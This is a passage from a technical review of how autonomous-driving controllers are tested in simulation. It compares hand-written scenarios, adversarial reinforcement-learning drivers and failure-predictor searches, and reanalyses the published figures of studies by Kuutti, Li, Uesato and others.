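Even when engineers have listed the right parameters, they cannot test every combination. With k values for each of d parameters, a full grid has kᵈ cases. Six parameters, such as two speeds, a gap, a braking force, road friction and visibility, give a million cases if each has ten values. At 20 seconds per case, that is about 230 days of simulated driving. Two more parameters raise it to 63 years. Running many simulations at once helps, but each added parameter still multiplies the work by ten.

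Testers often reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. For the six parameters, this takes fewer than 200 tests. These tests will find any failure that depends on just two parameters, such as low friction together with a short gap. But they may miss a failure that also requires a particular speed, because three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values and 200 tests can cover at most 200 of them.

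Testers can also draw the values at random, as the developers of the two car followers did. This avoids the fixed gaps between grid points, but the tests still cover a large space thinly. Practitioners in the 2026 review said automated methods have the same problem, because even simple cases need many parameters. The growth in combinations is a reason to choose tests carefully, whether a person or an algorithm chooses them.

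### Traffic that follows a fixed script

In the simplest scenarios, the other vehicles follow a path and timetable that the engineer set in advance. The script computes the traffic's next state from its current state alone. Reactive traffic also uses the state of the tested car, so the other vehicles can respond to what that car does.

A scripted test can become easy when the policy behaves in a way the script's writer did not expect. Suppose the script makes the lead car do an emergency stop after 60 seconds, to test the follower at a headway of 2 seconds. If the follower has dropped back to 4 seconds by then, the test is easy. A reactive lead car could wait for the headway to shrink before braking.

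Scripts can also let careless driving pass. Li and colleagues consider a car that merges onto a main road without slowing down or looking. An approaching car travels at the same speed, and the two collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at once, so they miss each other whenever their starting distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres. If the merging car starts 50 metres away and the other car is equally likely to start anywhere from 0 to 100 metres away, the merging car passes 80 percent of the tests. A useful script has to set up a crash that will happen unless the car changes its behaviour.

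Song, Nouri and colleagues found that the car company was already moving from static towards reactive tests. But a simulated vehicle that responds to the tested car can also cause crashes that no driver could have avoided.

### Failures that need a sequence of moves

A parameter grid usually describes the start of a scenario and perhaps one manoeuvre. But in a five-minute car-following episode with a decision every 40 milliseconds, the lead car's action is chosen 7,500 times. If the only options were to brake or accelerate, there would be 2⁷⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 2,258 digits.

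That number exaggerates the difficulty, because changing a few choices usually makes no difference to the outcome. In a more realistic model, the lead car chooses one of ten manoeuvres every ten seconds, or 30 times per episode. If the follower crashes only after three particular manoeuvres in a row, random choices produce that sequence in about 2.8 percent of episodes, so a test of 120 episodes, or ten hours, has about a 97 percent chance of including it. If the crash needs five particular manoeuvres in a row, the same test has only about a 3 percent chance of including them.

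An engineer who understood the weakness could write the five-manoeuvre script at once, but one who didn't would have 100,000 possible sequences of five to choose from. If the first two or three manoeuvres brought the cars closer together, a search could use that feedback to keep those manoeuvres and vary the rest. If the first four had no visible effect, feedback would do little to guide the search.

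### The assumption behind small test suites

Instead of trying every combination, engineers test a few very hard cases and reasonably assume that a controller that passes them will also pass the many easier ones. For example, a car that can handle a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead should be able to handle one who steps out 40 metres ahead.

Li and colleagues made the assumption precise enough to test. They call one case "more critical" than another, meaning harder, if every response that is safe in the harder case is also safe in the easier one. They call an autopilot *rational* if passing a case implies passing every easier case. The ordering is partial, so for some pairs of cases neither is harder. For example, if one case has a closer approaching car and another has less room to stop after the junction, a response that is safe in either case may be unsafe in the other.

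The tests involve a car that has to give way. It must either wait or cross in front of an approaching car, and another vehicle has stopped on its route beyond the crossing. This is hardest when the approaching car travels at the speed limit. Let t be the time the tested car takes to reach the crossing, and u its speed on arrival. Crossing first is safe only if the approaching car starts at least t times the speed limit away from the crossing, and the stopped vehicle is far enough beyond it for the tested car to brake from u to a stop. For instance, if the tested car needs 3 seconds and the speed limit is 10 metres per second, the approaching car must start at least 30 metres away.

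These two distances mark the hardest case in which the car can safely go first. Increasing either one makes the case easier. A rational autopilot that passes a test at or near this limit would therefore also pass all the easier cases with the same starting position and speed.

### The test on eight autopilots

The researchers tried this in simulation on eight openly available autopilots. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL are modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end AI systems. Each autopilot drove through four types of scenario: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, and crossing intersections with yield signs or with traffic lights.

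All four end-to-end systems failed unsafely in cases easier than ones they had passed, but only one of the modular systems, Apollo, did. The table shows these failures as a share of the test cases of each type.

| Autopilot | Scenario type | Failures in easier cases |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Merging | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | Intersection with traffic lights | 7.3% |
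| Transfuser | Merging | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | Merging | 4.9% |
| Apollo (modular) | Lane change | 3.9% |

The contrast between end-to-end and modular systems is a little stronger than it appears in the table. In some scenario types, an autopilot failed from every starting state, for example by never moving, so it had no passes that a failure in an easier test could contradict. Without these cases, the end-to-end systems broke the assumption in five of ten combinations of autopilot and scenario type, and the modular systems in one of 14.

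These failures are unusually clear evidence of a fault, because the manoeuvre that kept the autopilot safe in the harder case would, by definition, also have kept it safe in the easier one. The end-to-end systems probably fail this way because ordinary training does not require rationality. For example, a network trained by behavioural cloning can match the recorded actions closely on average while handling some easy cases worse than harder ones.

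Hard cases still exposed many failures. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the autopilots failed between 47.5 and 71.5 percent of test cases because they misjudged whether they could cross in time when it was close to the limit of what was possible. A suite of hard cases would have found those failures quickly, but it would have given the false impression that the easier cases were covered too.

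Irrationality can also make a car too cautious. Apollo waited unnecessarily in 12.7 percent of the merging cases, even though it had gone ahead safely in harder ones.

The percentages depend on which distances the researchers tried, so they are not failure rates on the road. The sample is also small and contains only open autopilots, which may differ from the systems in commercial robotaxis.

The experiment does not show that an automated search would have found the missed cases. The researchers defined the scenario types themselves, varied the distances systematically, and did not test an adversary for comparison. At the rates in the table, random sampling within the right scenario type would find such a failure after about 14 to 59 tests on average, so a tester would not need an adversary. An adversary might even do worse if its reward rises as the gap between the cars shrinks, because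 it may then concentrate on the hardest cases and so rely on the same assumption as the small test suite.

### Starting partway through a manoeuvre

Li and colleagues also tested a second assumption, which they call *determinacy*. Under this assumption, a car that completes a manoeuvre safely should also succeed when a test starts from any point along the way. A determinate autopilot needs far fewer tests, since one successful stop from high speed also covers all the lower speeds the car passed through.

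Under constant braking, the distance a car still needs to stop depends only on its current speed. A car that brakes from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops in 90 metres. After 14.4 metres it has slowed to 27.5 metres per second and has 75.6 metres still to go. A car that starts braking from 27.5 metres per second at the same rate also needs 75.6 metres.

Seven of the eight autopilots failed this test for braking, and all eight failed it for acceleration. When Apollo started at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than when it passed through that speed while braking from 30. For Autoware the difference was 22.1 metres. A car at that speed covers either distance in slightly less than a second, so a delay before full braking could explain much of the difference. In that case, the two situations differ because one car is already braking and the other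 is not, but the tester still cannot treat a stop from 30 as proof of a safe stop from 27.5.

In another test, the Carla autopilot approached an intersection at 5 metres per second and crossed safely in front of another car. Partway through, Carla was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the other car was 20.75 metres from the crossing. When the researchers started a new test from the same positions and speeds, Carla accelerated more slowly and the cars collided. Carla is one of the modular systems, so this weakness is not specific to end-to-end networks.

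The starting point of a scripted test matters more than it seems to, because a policy can pass from the chosen start and still fail from a state in the middle of the same drive. In traffic, the policy might reach that state by a different route.

### What hand-written tests do better

People who write scenarios by hand can use knowledge that a search algorithm may not have. The EU's cut-in formula reflects a judgement about how quickly a car should react and how hard it should brake. Traffic law also sets rules about who has priority, but Li and colleagues note that simulators often don't expose the information needed to check such rules automatically. Someone has to work out what the rule requires and build the check.

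Accident reports describe situations known to occur, and automation can make the reports easier to use. Safa and colleagues used a language model to turn crash descriptions and sketches into simulations, then generated 2,000 variations that consistently reproduced the intended traffic violations. The model extracted the vehicles' trajectories with 98 percent accuracy, measured against descriptions that people had prepared. Crash investigators still supply the underlying scenario when a computer varies the details.

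Written scenarios are also easy to interpret and repeat. An engineer can read "a car cuts in 25 metres ahead while travelling 50 km/h slower", understand what happened, and run the same test on the next version of the software. Practitioners in the 2026 review found the output of one reinforcement-learning tester difficult to interpret, and they worried that searching only for rule violations would produce unrealistic situations. They thought highly of a method by Li and colleagues that calculates the hardest manageable cases from a car's braking and acceleration, because differences between software versions are clearest near those limits.

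A search can only find failures in situations it can create. An algorithm that controls only the lead car's speed will never put a pedestrian in the road, break a sensor or cut the connection to a remote operator, however long it runs. The EU rules require tests of failures in sensors and other components, and of lost remote connections for vehicles that depend on them. An engineer can write those tests directly or let the algorithm control these hazards too.

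## The 2020 car-following experiment

In their car-following study, Kuutti and colleagues use a neural network to drive the lead car in ways meant to make the follower crash. They claim in the abstract "a significant benefit over manual testing methods", so the study is a good test of the case for adversarial testing.

The reinforcement-learning follower's training included about two hundred emergency stops on roads of varying grip. The imitation follower learned from two hours of driving by the simulator's built-in driver. According to the 2019 paper by Kuutti and colleagues that introduced it, the recordings covered only dry roads and a lead car that never braked harder than 2 metres per second squared. The network therefore had no example of an emergency stop.

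### Training the adversary

Every 40 milliseconds, the adversary receives the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed between the cars, and the headway. It then sets the lead car's acceleration for the next step. It has no access to the follower's weights.

It learns by advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that trains two networks together. The actor chooses the acceleration, and the critic estimates V(s), the expected discounted sum of future rewards from state s. After n steps, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

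A ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀).

If the advantage, A, is positive, the actions turned out better than expected, and training makes them more likely. The actor outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve and draws the acceleration from that curve, so it keeps trying different accelerations. It also has a small memory, which helps with manoeuvres that last several seconds.

The reward at each step is

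min(1/headway, 100).

Each step at a headway of 2 seconds earns a reward of 0.5, and each step at half a second earns 2, so near misses are also rewarded. A crash ends the episode, and five uneventful minutes at 2 seconds earn 0.5 × 7,500, or 3,750. Crashing therefore earns more than continuing only because future rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, an endless future at a 2-second headway is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50, while a single step at a hundredth of a second or less earns 100.

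The researchers limited the lead car's acceleration to between −6 and 2 metres per second squared so that its driving would be plausible and crashes would be the follower's fault. They criticised an earlier study whose unconstrained adversary approached its target from behind at high speed. They also tried four speed ranges for the lead car. Road friction varied between 0.4 and 1.0 from episode to episode, as in the manual tests, and the adversary could not observe it either.

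The team trained five adversaries for each combination of follower and speed range, with 2,500 episodes per adversary. The total was 100,000 episodes (2 × 4 × 5 × 2,500), or over 8,000 simulated hours according to the paper.

### What the adversary found

Neither follower had crashed in its ten hours of manual testing. The table gives the adversary's results, averaged over the five training runs.

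| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Imitation: collisions per run | Imitation: episodes to first collision | Reinforcement: collisions per run | Reinforcement: episodes to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | 563.2 | 0 | none |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1,030.8 | 1.2 | 2,451.0 |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 245.3 | 0 | none |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 579.2 | 2.0 | 922.3 |

In total, the imitation follower crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning follower 16 times, in up to 50,000 episodes each.

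This reversed the ranking from the manual tests, in which the imitation follower's headway never fell below 1.738 seconds, while the other follower's fell to 1.114. Kuutti and colleagues note that the imitation follower would seem safer from those results. The difference in training makes the reversal less surprising. The lead car braked hard only about once an hour in the manual tests, so each follower faced about ten emergency stops in ten hours. The rest of the time, the imitation follower performed well at roughly the task it had learned.

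The 2020 paper says that both followers had trained at lead-car speeds of 17 to 30 metres per second, and the reinforcement-learning follower had no collisions in that range. But the 2019 paper by Kuutti and colleagues that introduced this follower gives its training range as 17 to 40. If the 2019 figure is correct, the six collisions in the 17 to 35 range happened within the follower's training speeds, and it is wrong to say that the follower never crashed at those speeds.

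The average waiting times of 245.3 and 922.3 cannot cover all five runs, because an average of five whole numbers cannot end in .3. They may leave out runs that never produced a collision, in which case the typical wait was longer than the table shows.

### The flaw in the imitation follower

The crashes showed that the imitation follower accelerates to close the gap when the headway is above 2 seconds, and keeps accelerating even if the lead car is already braking and the two speeds are far apart.

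Headway alone does not reveal this danger. Suppose the follower is travelling at 25 metres per second, 60 metres behind the lead car. Its headway is 2.4 seconds whether the lead car is travelling at 25 metres per second or 17. At 25 the gap stays the same, but at 17 it will close in 7.5 seconds unless one of the cars changes speed. The network also receives the difference in speed, but a later paper, *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021), suggests that it learned to treat headway as more important because the recorded driver always kept a headway of 2 seconds.

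The 2020 paper describes two ways adversaries exploited the mistake. In one training run, the lead car sped up and slowed down repeatedly until the follower rushed up behind it, then braked as hard as it could. In another, the lead car slowed down once, accelerated to its top speed, and braked after the follower sped up to catch it. Both examples come from the 17–30 range, so they involve only speeds at which the imitation follower had trained.

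A competent controller could probably have avoided most of these crashes. This claim is hardest to defend on a slippery road. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, tyres can slow a car by only about 3.9 metres per second squared, but the adversary's limit is 6 on every road. Suppose the lead car nevertheless brakes at 6, from 30 metres per second to its minimum of 12. A follower that starts at the same speed with a 2-second headway, reacts after a full second and then brakes at 3.9 loses about 32 metres of its 60-metre gap. It avoids a collision because the lead car is never allowed to stop. This calculation assumes that the follower is not already rushing forward, which a competent one would not be.

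### The same ten hours

Kuutti and colleagues do not compare the two kinds of testing at equal budgets. The calculations below are not in their paper but use only its published figures.

The ten hours of manual testing amount to 120 episodes. The adversary took 245 to 1,031 episodes on average, or about 20 to 86 hours, to cause its first collision with the imitation follower, depending on the speed range. An adversary stopped after ten hours would typically have found no collisions either. Against the reinforcement-learning follower, the first collision took at least 77 hours on average, and in two of the four speed ranges the adversary never caused one. Each follower received about 417 times as many adversarial episodes as manual ones.

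It is also unclear whether the adversary found its first crash any sooner than more manual testing would have. If the imitation follower crashed in one manual episode out of 245, manual testing would find a crash after 245 episodes on average, as quickly as the adversary did in its best speed range. A follower with that crash rate would still have a 61 percent chance of completing 120 episodes without a crash. At one crash in 1,031 episodes, the adversary's slowest average, the chance would be 89 percent, so the crash-free manual record is compatible with either rate.

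The number of crashes is much better evidence. In the two speed ranges that fall within the manual test's range, the imitation follower crashed in 4,009 of 25,000 adversarial episodes, or 16 percent. The manual test produced no crashes, which by the rule of three puts its crash rate below 2.5 percent. The adversary therefore caused crashes at least six times as often per episode, even with its training episodes included. Luck in the manual test can't plausibly explain a difference that large, although the scripted episodes may have been similar enough to one another that the limit should be somewhat higher than 2.5 percent.

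None of this holds for the reinforcement-learning follower, which crashed 16 times in 50,000 adversarial episodes, or about once in 3,100. At the same crash rate, the manual test would still have had a 96 percent chance of finding no crashes in 120 episodes. So for this follower, the experiment gives no evidence that the adversary caused more crashes per episode than the manual test. It shows only that a very long test found rare crashes that a short one missed.

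### Speeds and braking in the two tests

The lead car drove at 17 to 40 metres per second in the manual tests, according to the 2020 paper. None of the adversary's four ranges matches this exactly:

| Adversary's range (m/s) | Compared with the manual range of 17–40 | Imitation collisions in five runs | Reinforcement collisions in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | Inside it, without the top 10 m/s | 2,433 | 0 |
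| 17–35 | Inside it, without the top 5 m/s | 1,576 | 6 |
| 12–30 | Extends 5 m/s below it | 3,998 | 0 |
| 12–35 | Extends 5 m/s below it | 3,220 | 10 |

About 64 percent of the imitation follower's crashes came from the two ranges that allowed slower driving than the manual test nominally did. Slower driving helped the adversary, but over a third of the crashes happened without it. The manual test's minimum speed was also not strict, since the 2019 paper on the reinforcement-learning follower shows an emergency stop in which the lead car slows from 26 metres per second to 12.

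A bigger difference is how often the lead car could brake hard. The 2020 paper gives both tests the same acceleration limits and describes the driving conditions as similar. But the 2019 papers say that the lead car in the manual tests stayed within 2 metres per second squared except during the hourly emergency stops. The adversary could brake at 6 metres per second squared at any time, with no limit on how often, and could time its braking for when the follower was accelerating.

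### What a random baseline would have settled

The adversarial tests differed from the manual ones in three ways: they ran longer, allowed frequent hard braking, and used a driver that learned. Only the learning is specific to adversarial testing. To isolate its effect, the researchers would have needed a lead car that made random manoeuvres under the adversary's limits for the same number of episodes.

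In a random-testing baseline, a lead car that drew a new acceleration every 40 milliseconds would be too easy to follow, because the changes would mostly cancel out. With a standard deviation of 3 metres per second squared, its speed would typically change by about 0.6 metres per second over one second, compared with 6 metres per second under full braking. A fairer baseline would choose whole manoeuvres at random, such as accelerating for five seconds and then braking hard for three. These might have exposed the imitation follower's mistake fairly quickly, since it appears when a lead car pulls away and then brakes.

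The group had the resources to run such a comparison. They had earlier trained the reinforcement-learning follower for 2,500 episodes in under 19 hours of computing, using a neural network in place of the slower simulator, and a random baseline of the same length would have needed no training.

The paper also reports no significance test, and its tables don't show how much the five runs varied. A test would hardly change the conclusion about the imitation follower's total number of crashes, but it would matter for the time to the first crash, because there are only five runs and the averages may exclude some of them.

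### Thousands of crashes, few kinds

The 11,227 crashes reflect a much smaller number of weaknesses. Kuutti and colleagues found that each training run tended to settle on a single way of causing collisions, which could differ a good deal between runs. Twenty runs attacked the imitation follower, so there would be about twenty methods even if each run had settled on a different one. The two methods that the paper describes exploit the same mistake, so retraining that removed it might stop both.

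The paper does not count distinct failures, so the total shows how reliably a trained adversary can repeat a crash, but not how much an engineer would learn from the crashes. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) also use reinforcement learning to find manoeuvres that make other cars crash, but they compare their method with earlier ones on the diversity and quality of the failures as well as on efficiency.

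Because results vary between runs, training five adversaries for 2,500 episodes each would probably reveal more than training one for 12,500. Once an adversary can reliably cause one kind of crash, further training does little to push it toward others.

In the experiment, the manual tests missed a serious weakness in the imitation follower, and a trained adversary triggered it far more often than those tests did. This is useful to an engineer who can run thousands of hours of simulation. The experiment does not show that the adversary finds a first failure sooner than random testing does, or that it finds more kinds of failure.

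### Repairing the followers

In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) then used adversaries to improve the imitation follower. They trained the follower and its adversaries at the same time, adjusting the follower's weights to make the adversaries' task harder and penalizing it for departing too far from its original driving.

Without that penalty, and with a single adversary that did not learn, the follower never crashed, but it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the lead car, too far to be useful. With the penalty and 25 adversaries learning in parallel, it drove almost exactly as it had originally in ordinary traffic. New adversaries caused an average of 78 collisions per run, down from 800. This is good evidence that the original crashes came from a fault that could be repaired, although the repair was incomplete.

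In *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks*, the researchers took the last second before each of more than 11,000 recorded collisions and used this data to train a network to predict both what the expert would do in each situation and what a car about to crash would do. A penalty pushed the two predictions apart. Five new adversaries, trained for up to 2,500 episodes each, never made the resulting follower crash. In an episode of repeated speeding up and slowing down that made the original follower crash, the new one kept a headway of at least 1.48 seconds, which supports the view that such crashes were avoidable.

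Both papers put each follower through the ordinary ten-hour test as well as the adversarial one, with the lead car at 12 to 30 metres per second in the adversarial test. Together they allow a wider comparison than the 2020 study did:

| Follower | Collisions in the ordinary test | Adversary's episodes to first collision | Adversary's collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation follower | 0 | 245 | 800 |
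| Trained with 1 learning adversary | 0 | 16 | 1,150 |
| Trained with 25 learning adversaries | 0 | 1,146 | 78 |
| Trained with 1 fixed adversary and the penalty | 55 | 3 | 2,490 |
| Standard mixture density network, no crash data | 1 | 684 | 63 |
| Trained on crash data, without the penalty | 2 | 1,998 | 51 |
| Trained on crash data, with the penalty | 0 | none | 0 |

The follower trained with one learning adversary is the best example in favour of adversarial testing. It passed the ordinary test with an average headway of 2.02 seconds, yet new adversaries made it crash after an average of 16 episodes, or at most 80 minutes of driving. An adversary that learned this quickly would have found the weakness well within the ten-hour budget. If ordinary episodes had also produced one crash in 16, the chance of completing 120 without a crash would have been about one in 2,300. But an adversary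 has hardly begun to learn after 16 episodes. The lower speeds, or a follower that could crash in response to almost any unusual driving, may explain this result better than a clever search does.

In two other rows, however, the ordinary test found crashes sooner than the adversary. The standard mixture density network crashed once within 120 episodes of ordinary testing, while the adversary needed 684 episodes on average to make it crash. The network trained on crash data without the penalty crashed twice in the ordinary test, while the adversary took 1,998 episodes to cause its first crash. Over whole runs, the adversary's crash rate against that network was 2.0 percent, hardly higher than the ordinary test's 1.7 percent. One or two crashes are too few to establish a rate, but a team that had replaced its ordinary tests with a short adversarial run could well have missed both problems.

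The ordinary and adversarial tests again ranked the two followers in opposite order, so an engineer would need both tests to compare them fully. In the ordinary test, the standard mixture density network crashed and the original imitation follower did not. Against adversaries, the mixture density network crashed about one-thirteenth as often as the original.

### At the speeds of the manual test

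In another paper from the same year, *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) gave the adversary the full manual speed range. They trained four new followers with a different reinforcement learning method. Two had help from "safety cages", simple rules that force the car to brake when the headway or the time to collision gets too short. They switched the cages off for testing, then trained three adversaries against each follower at 17 to 40 metres per second and another three at 12 to 30.

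The two followers with larger networks kept a safe distance in both speed ranges, as they had in the ordinary test. Of the two with deliberately small networks, the one trained without safety cages crashed in all 120 ordinary episodes, and adversaries made it crash too. The one trained with safety cages avoided collisions in both kinds of test, although the adversary got much closer to it at the lower speeds.

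For these four followers, the adversary therefore found no collision problem that the ordinary test had missed. An adversary can only find weaknesses that exist, so this result does not count against the method, but it shows that the dramatic result for the imitation follower was partly due to that follower. The study did not test the two original followers at 17 to 40, so it does not fill that gap in the 2020 comparison.

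### Ranking controllers by time to the first crash

The 2020 paper proposes using adversarial testing to compare controllers, measuring both the number of crashes and the time to the first one. Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024), in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, object to comparisons based on the first crash. The time an adversary takes to cause it depends partly on the adversary's training algorithm and on chance, so it may not reliably distinguish two controllers of similar quality. The crashes may also differ in how hard they were to cause.

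The *ARC* results illustrate the problem of chance variation in training. Followers trained with five and with ten learning adversaries lasted almost equally long before their first crash (538 and 532 episodes), but went on to crash 456 and 224 times. This problem matters less for the original pair of followers, because the difference between 11,227 crashes and 16 is too large to attribute to chance in training.

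Zhu and colleagues propose a different measure. Their adversary is rewarded for getting close to the follower but penalised for a collision, so it learns to drive as aggressively as the follower can tolerate. A safer follower should tolerate harder braking. They tried it on two followers that use the same car-following formula, one with a minimum spacing of 10 metres and the other with 20. Across three training runs for each, the adversaries braked harder in front of the follower with the larger spacing, as expected. They knew in advance which follower should be safer, and neither was a learned policy, so the measure is still unproven on a pair like the one in the 2020 experiment.

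## Experiments that search with a learned failure predictor

Uesato and colleagues compared adversarial testing with random testing two years before the car-following study, which lacks that comparison. Their adversary chooses only the starting conditions of each episode, such as the shape of the road, and doesn't drive another car. It uses a learned failure predictor to guide the choice.

### How the search works

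For the car follower, a computer would log whether the follower crashed in each training episode, along with the episode's starting conditions x, which might be both cars' speeds, the gap between them and the road's grip. It would also log θ, which consists of how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training algorithm was adding to the actions. After training, an engineer would fit a neural network f(x, θ) to the log to estimate the chance of a crash.

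To test the finished policy, the computer draws n sets of starting conditions from the distribution that random testing would use. It scores them all with the network, which is much faster than simulating them, and runs only the set with the highest estimate. If the follower survives, the computer draws n new sets and tries again.

The search draws every candidate from the ordinary distribution and only skips those that look easy, so any situation it tests could also arise in random testing. This avoids a weakness of the 2020 experiment, in which the adversary could brake hard far more often than the lead car in the manual tests.

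### Why the failures of weaker versions help

The finished policy fails too rarely to provide enough failures for the predictor to learn from. One of the policies in the 2018 experiment failed once in about 110,000 episodes, so collecting a hundred failures would take about 11 million episodes. Earlier versions of the same policy failed much more often.

Uesato and colleagues explain the benefit with an idealised case in which the chance of failure splits into two factors:

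f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ).

Here g(x) is how hard the conditions are, and h(θ) is how prone that version of the policy is to fail. If a version from midway through training fails 100 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes gives 100 times as many failures to learn g from. h is still hard to learn for the final version, but the search doesn't need it, because it multiplies every candidate's score by the same number and so doesn't change their ranking.

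If early versions of a policy crashed on fast straights and the final one crashes only on slippery bends, a predictor trained on the log will direct the search to the wrong roads. Uesato and colleagues also discarded the start of the log, because a policy fails almost everywhere early in training and those failures reveal little about which conditions are hard.

### The 2018 experiment

In the driving task, a policy steers a simulated racing car around a track described by 12 numbers and fails if the car hits a wall. In the humanoid task, a policy has to keep a simulated body standing from a given starting pose and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The researchers trained five policies for each task. The table gives the expected number of episodes to find one failure, as the median over the five policies with the range in brackets.

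| Task | Failure predictor | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

The median speed-up was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The smallest speed-ups were 65-fold and 2,100-fold, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. Each humanoid policy had trained on fewer than 300,000 episodes. By the rule of three, random testing of the median policy would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, so a team that tested this policy for as many episodes as it was trained on could still have seen no failures.

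The size of the pool, n, limits these speed-ups. If P is the failure rate under random testing, the chosen candidate's chance of failure cannot exceed the chance that at least one of the n candidates would fail, which is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. The driving search used pools of 1,000 and the humanoid search pools of 10,000, so their maximum failure rates were about 63 percent and 8.7 percent. The searches actually found a failure about once in 5 episodes and once in 33, or 20 percent and 3 percent. On these median figures, both predictors achieved roughly a third of the failure rate a perfect one could have. Pools ten times as large made the searches about twice as fast, and pools a tenth of the size raised the median number of episodes needed to find a failure to 23 and 173. At every pool size tried, the search was still much faster than random testing.

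The gain is smaller when measured in time. Random testing took 2.7 hours on average to find a driving failure. The search took 1.1 minutes, plus 5 minutes to train the predictor, which made it 27 times as fast. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours, while the search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which made it 61 times as fast.

The researchers also tried replaying the conditions that caused failures in training, starting with the most recent. This simple method uses the same log but no predictor. For the humanoid, replay took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, 11 times fewer than random testing but about 300 times more than the predictor. One of the five policies had learned to handle every logged failure, so replay found nothing and the researchers had to use random testing instead. Replay didn't help with driving. Those policies had trained on sharper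 bends than the test allowed, so fewer than 20 of the logged failures could occur in the test, and none of those still caused a crash.

The search stops at the first failure, so this experiment measures how quickly a tester finds one failure and does not count different weaknesses. The team also used the predictor to estimate the overall failure rate by importance sampling, which took 14 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. This is some indirect evidence that the predictor did not give very low scores to a large group of failures, since that would have made the estimates erratic.

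### An independent test on a braking controller

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the method on a policy that must brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. In the simple version, only the car's initial speed varies. Random testing took an average of 10,738 episodes to find a failure, compared with 6 for the search using the predictor. In a harder version, which adds a patch of road with different grip, random testing took an average of 22,252 episodes and the search using the predictor took 36.

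The gains were as large as the original ones, but the quality of the predictor varied a lot with how training had gone. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can get worse for a while and then recover, which fills the log with failures that the final version no longer has. Limiting the size of each training step had little effect on this.

The researchers also fitted a probability distribution to the conditions of past failures and drew new tests from it. This method needed an average of 4 episodes to find a failure in the harder version of the task, but 3,991 in the simple one. They attribute the slow result to logged failures that occurred under conditions far from those where the final policy failed. The simple version is also a weak test of any search method, because speed is the only variable and an engineer might have found the failures in a few dozen runs by trying speeds in small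 steps.

### Searching for worse conditions

A failure predictor can guide changes that make a candidate more likely to fail, as well as pick the best candidate from a random pool. INDAGO, a tool presented by Biagiola and Tonella (2023) in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, uses the predictor this way. It starts from random conditions or a logged failure, alters a value, and keeps the change if the predicted chance of failure rises. To choose the value, it can calculate which one changes the prediction most steeply. Hill climbing applies this process to a single candidate, while a genetic algorithm applies it to a population and also swaps values between members. INDAGO runs only the final candidate in the simulator.

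The experiments compared methods on three tasks. In Parking, a car has to reach a marked space without hitting parked cars. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot has to walk for 300 steps without falling. In the third task, which uses the DonkeyCar simulator, a small car has to follow a track using camera images. Each method proposed 100 sets of conditions, and the table gives the number that caused a failure, averaged over ten repetitions. Both INDAGO rows are for searches that started from logged failures.

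| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a random pool (the 2018 method) | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

On this humanoid, Biagiola and Tonella report that the 2018 method found significantly more failures than random testing, but both averages round to 1, so the gain was far smaller than the 3,100-fold gain on the earlier humanoid. The two experiments used different tasks and different logs. This policy had trained for about 7,000 episodes instead of 275,000, so the predictor had only 270 usable failures to learn from. The policies here also failed about once in 100 random episodes, so no method could have been more than about 100 times as good as random testing.

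INDAGO's predictors were quite inaccurate. On Parking, only 24 percent of the conditions the predictor flagged were real failures, and it missed 83 percent of the failures in the test data. The search still worked because it only requires the predictor to compare two candidates and pick the one more likely to fail.

On Parking, replaying the logged failures found 31 failures without any search, more than either version of INDAGO found. Biagiola and Tonella therefore trained a second set of policies in easier conditions, for which replay found an average of 1, 1 and 2 failures on the three tasks. They also replaced the pass-or-fail predictor with one trained on how close a policy came to failing, measured for example by how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Hill climbing from random starting points then found 3, 12 and 10 failures, while random testing never averaged more than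 1. This is better evidence for the search than the first comparison, because replayed failures could account for so few of the failures it found.

To find more kinds of failure, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, gave INDAGO a second goal of choosing conditions unlike those it had already selected. On Parking, the median number of failures fell from 14.5 to 10, but the number of distinct failures, counted by clustering similar behaviour, rose from 5 to 7. Distinct failures rose from 3 to 5.5 on DonkeyCar and stayed at 1 on Humanoid. The new version also found its first failure up to 67 percent sooner, but this figure is less convincing because the original INDAGO's times barely varied over 50 runs and so probably reflect a fixed allowance for each search.

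### Predicting the whole episode

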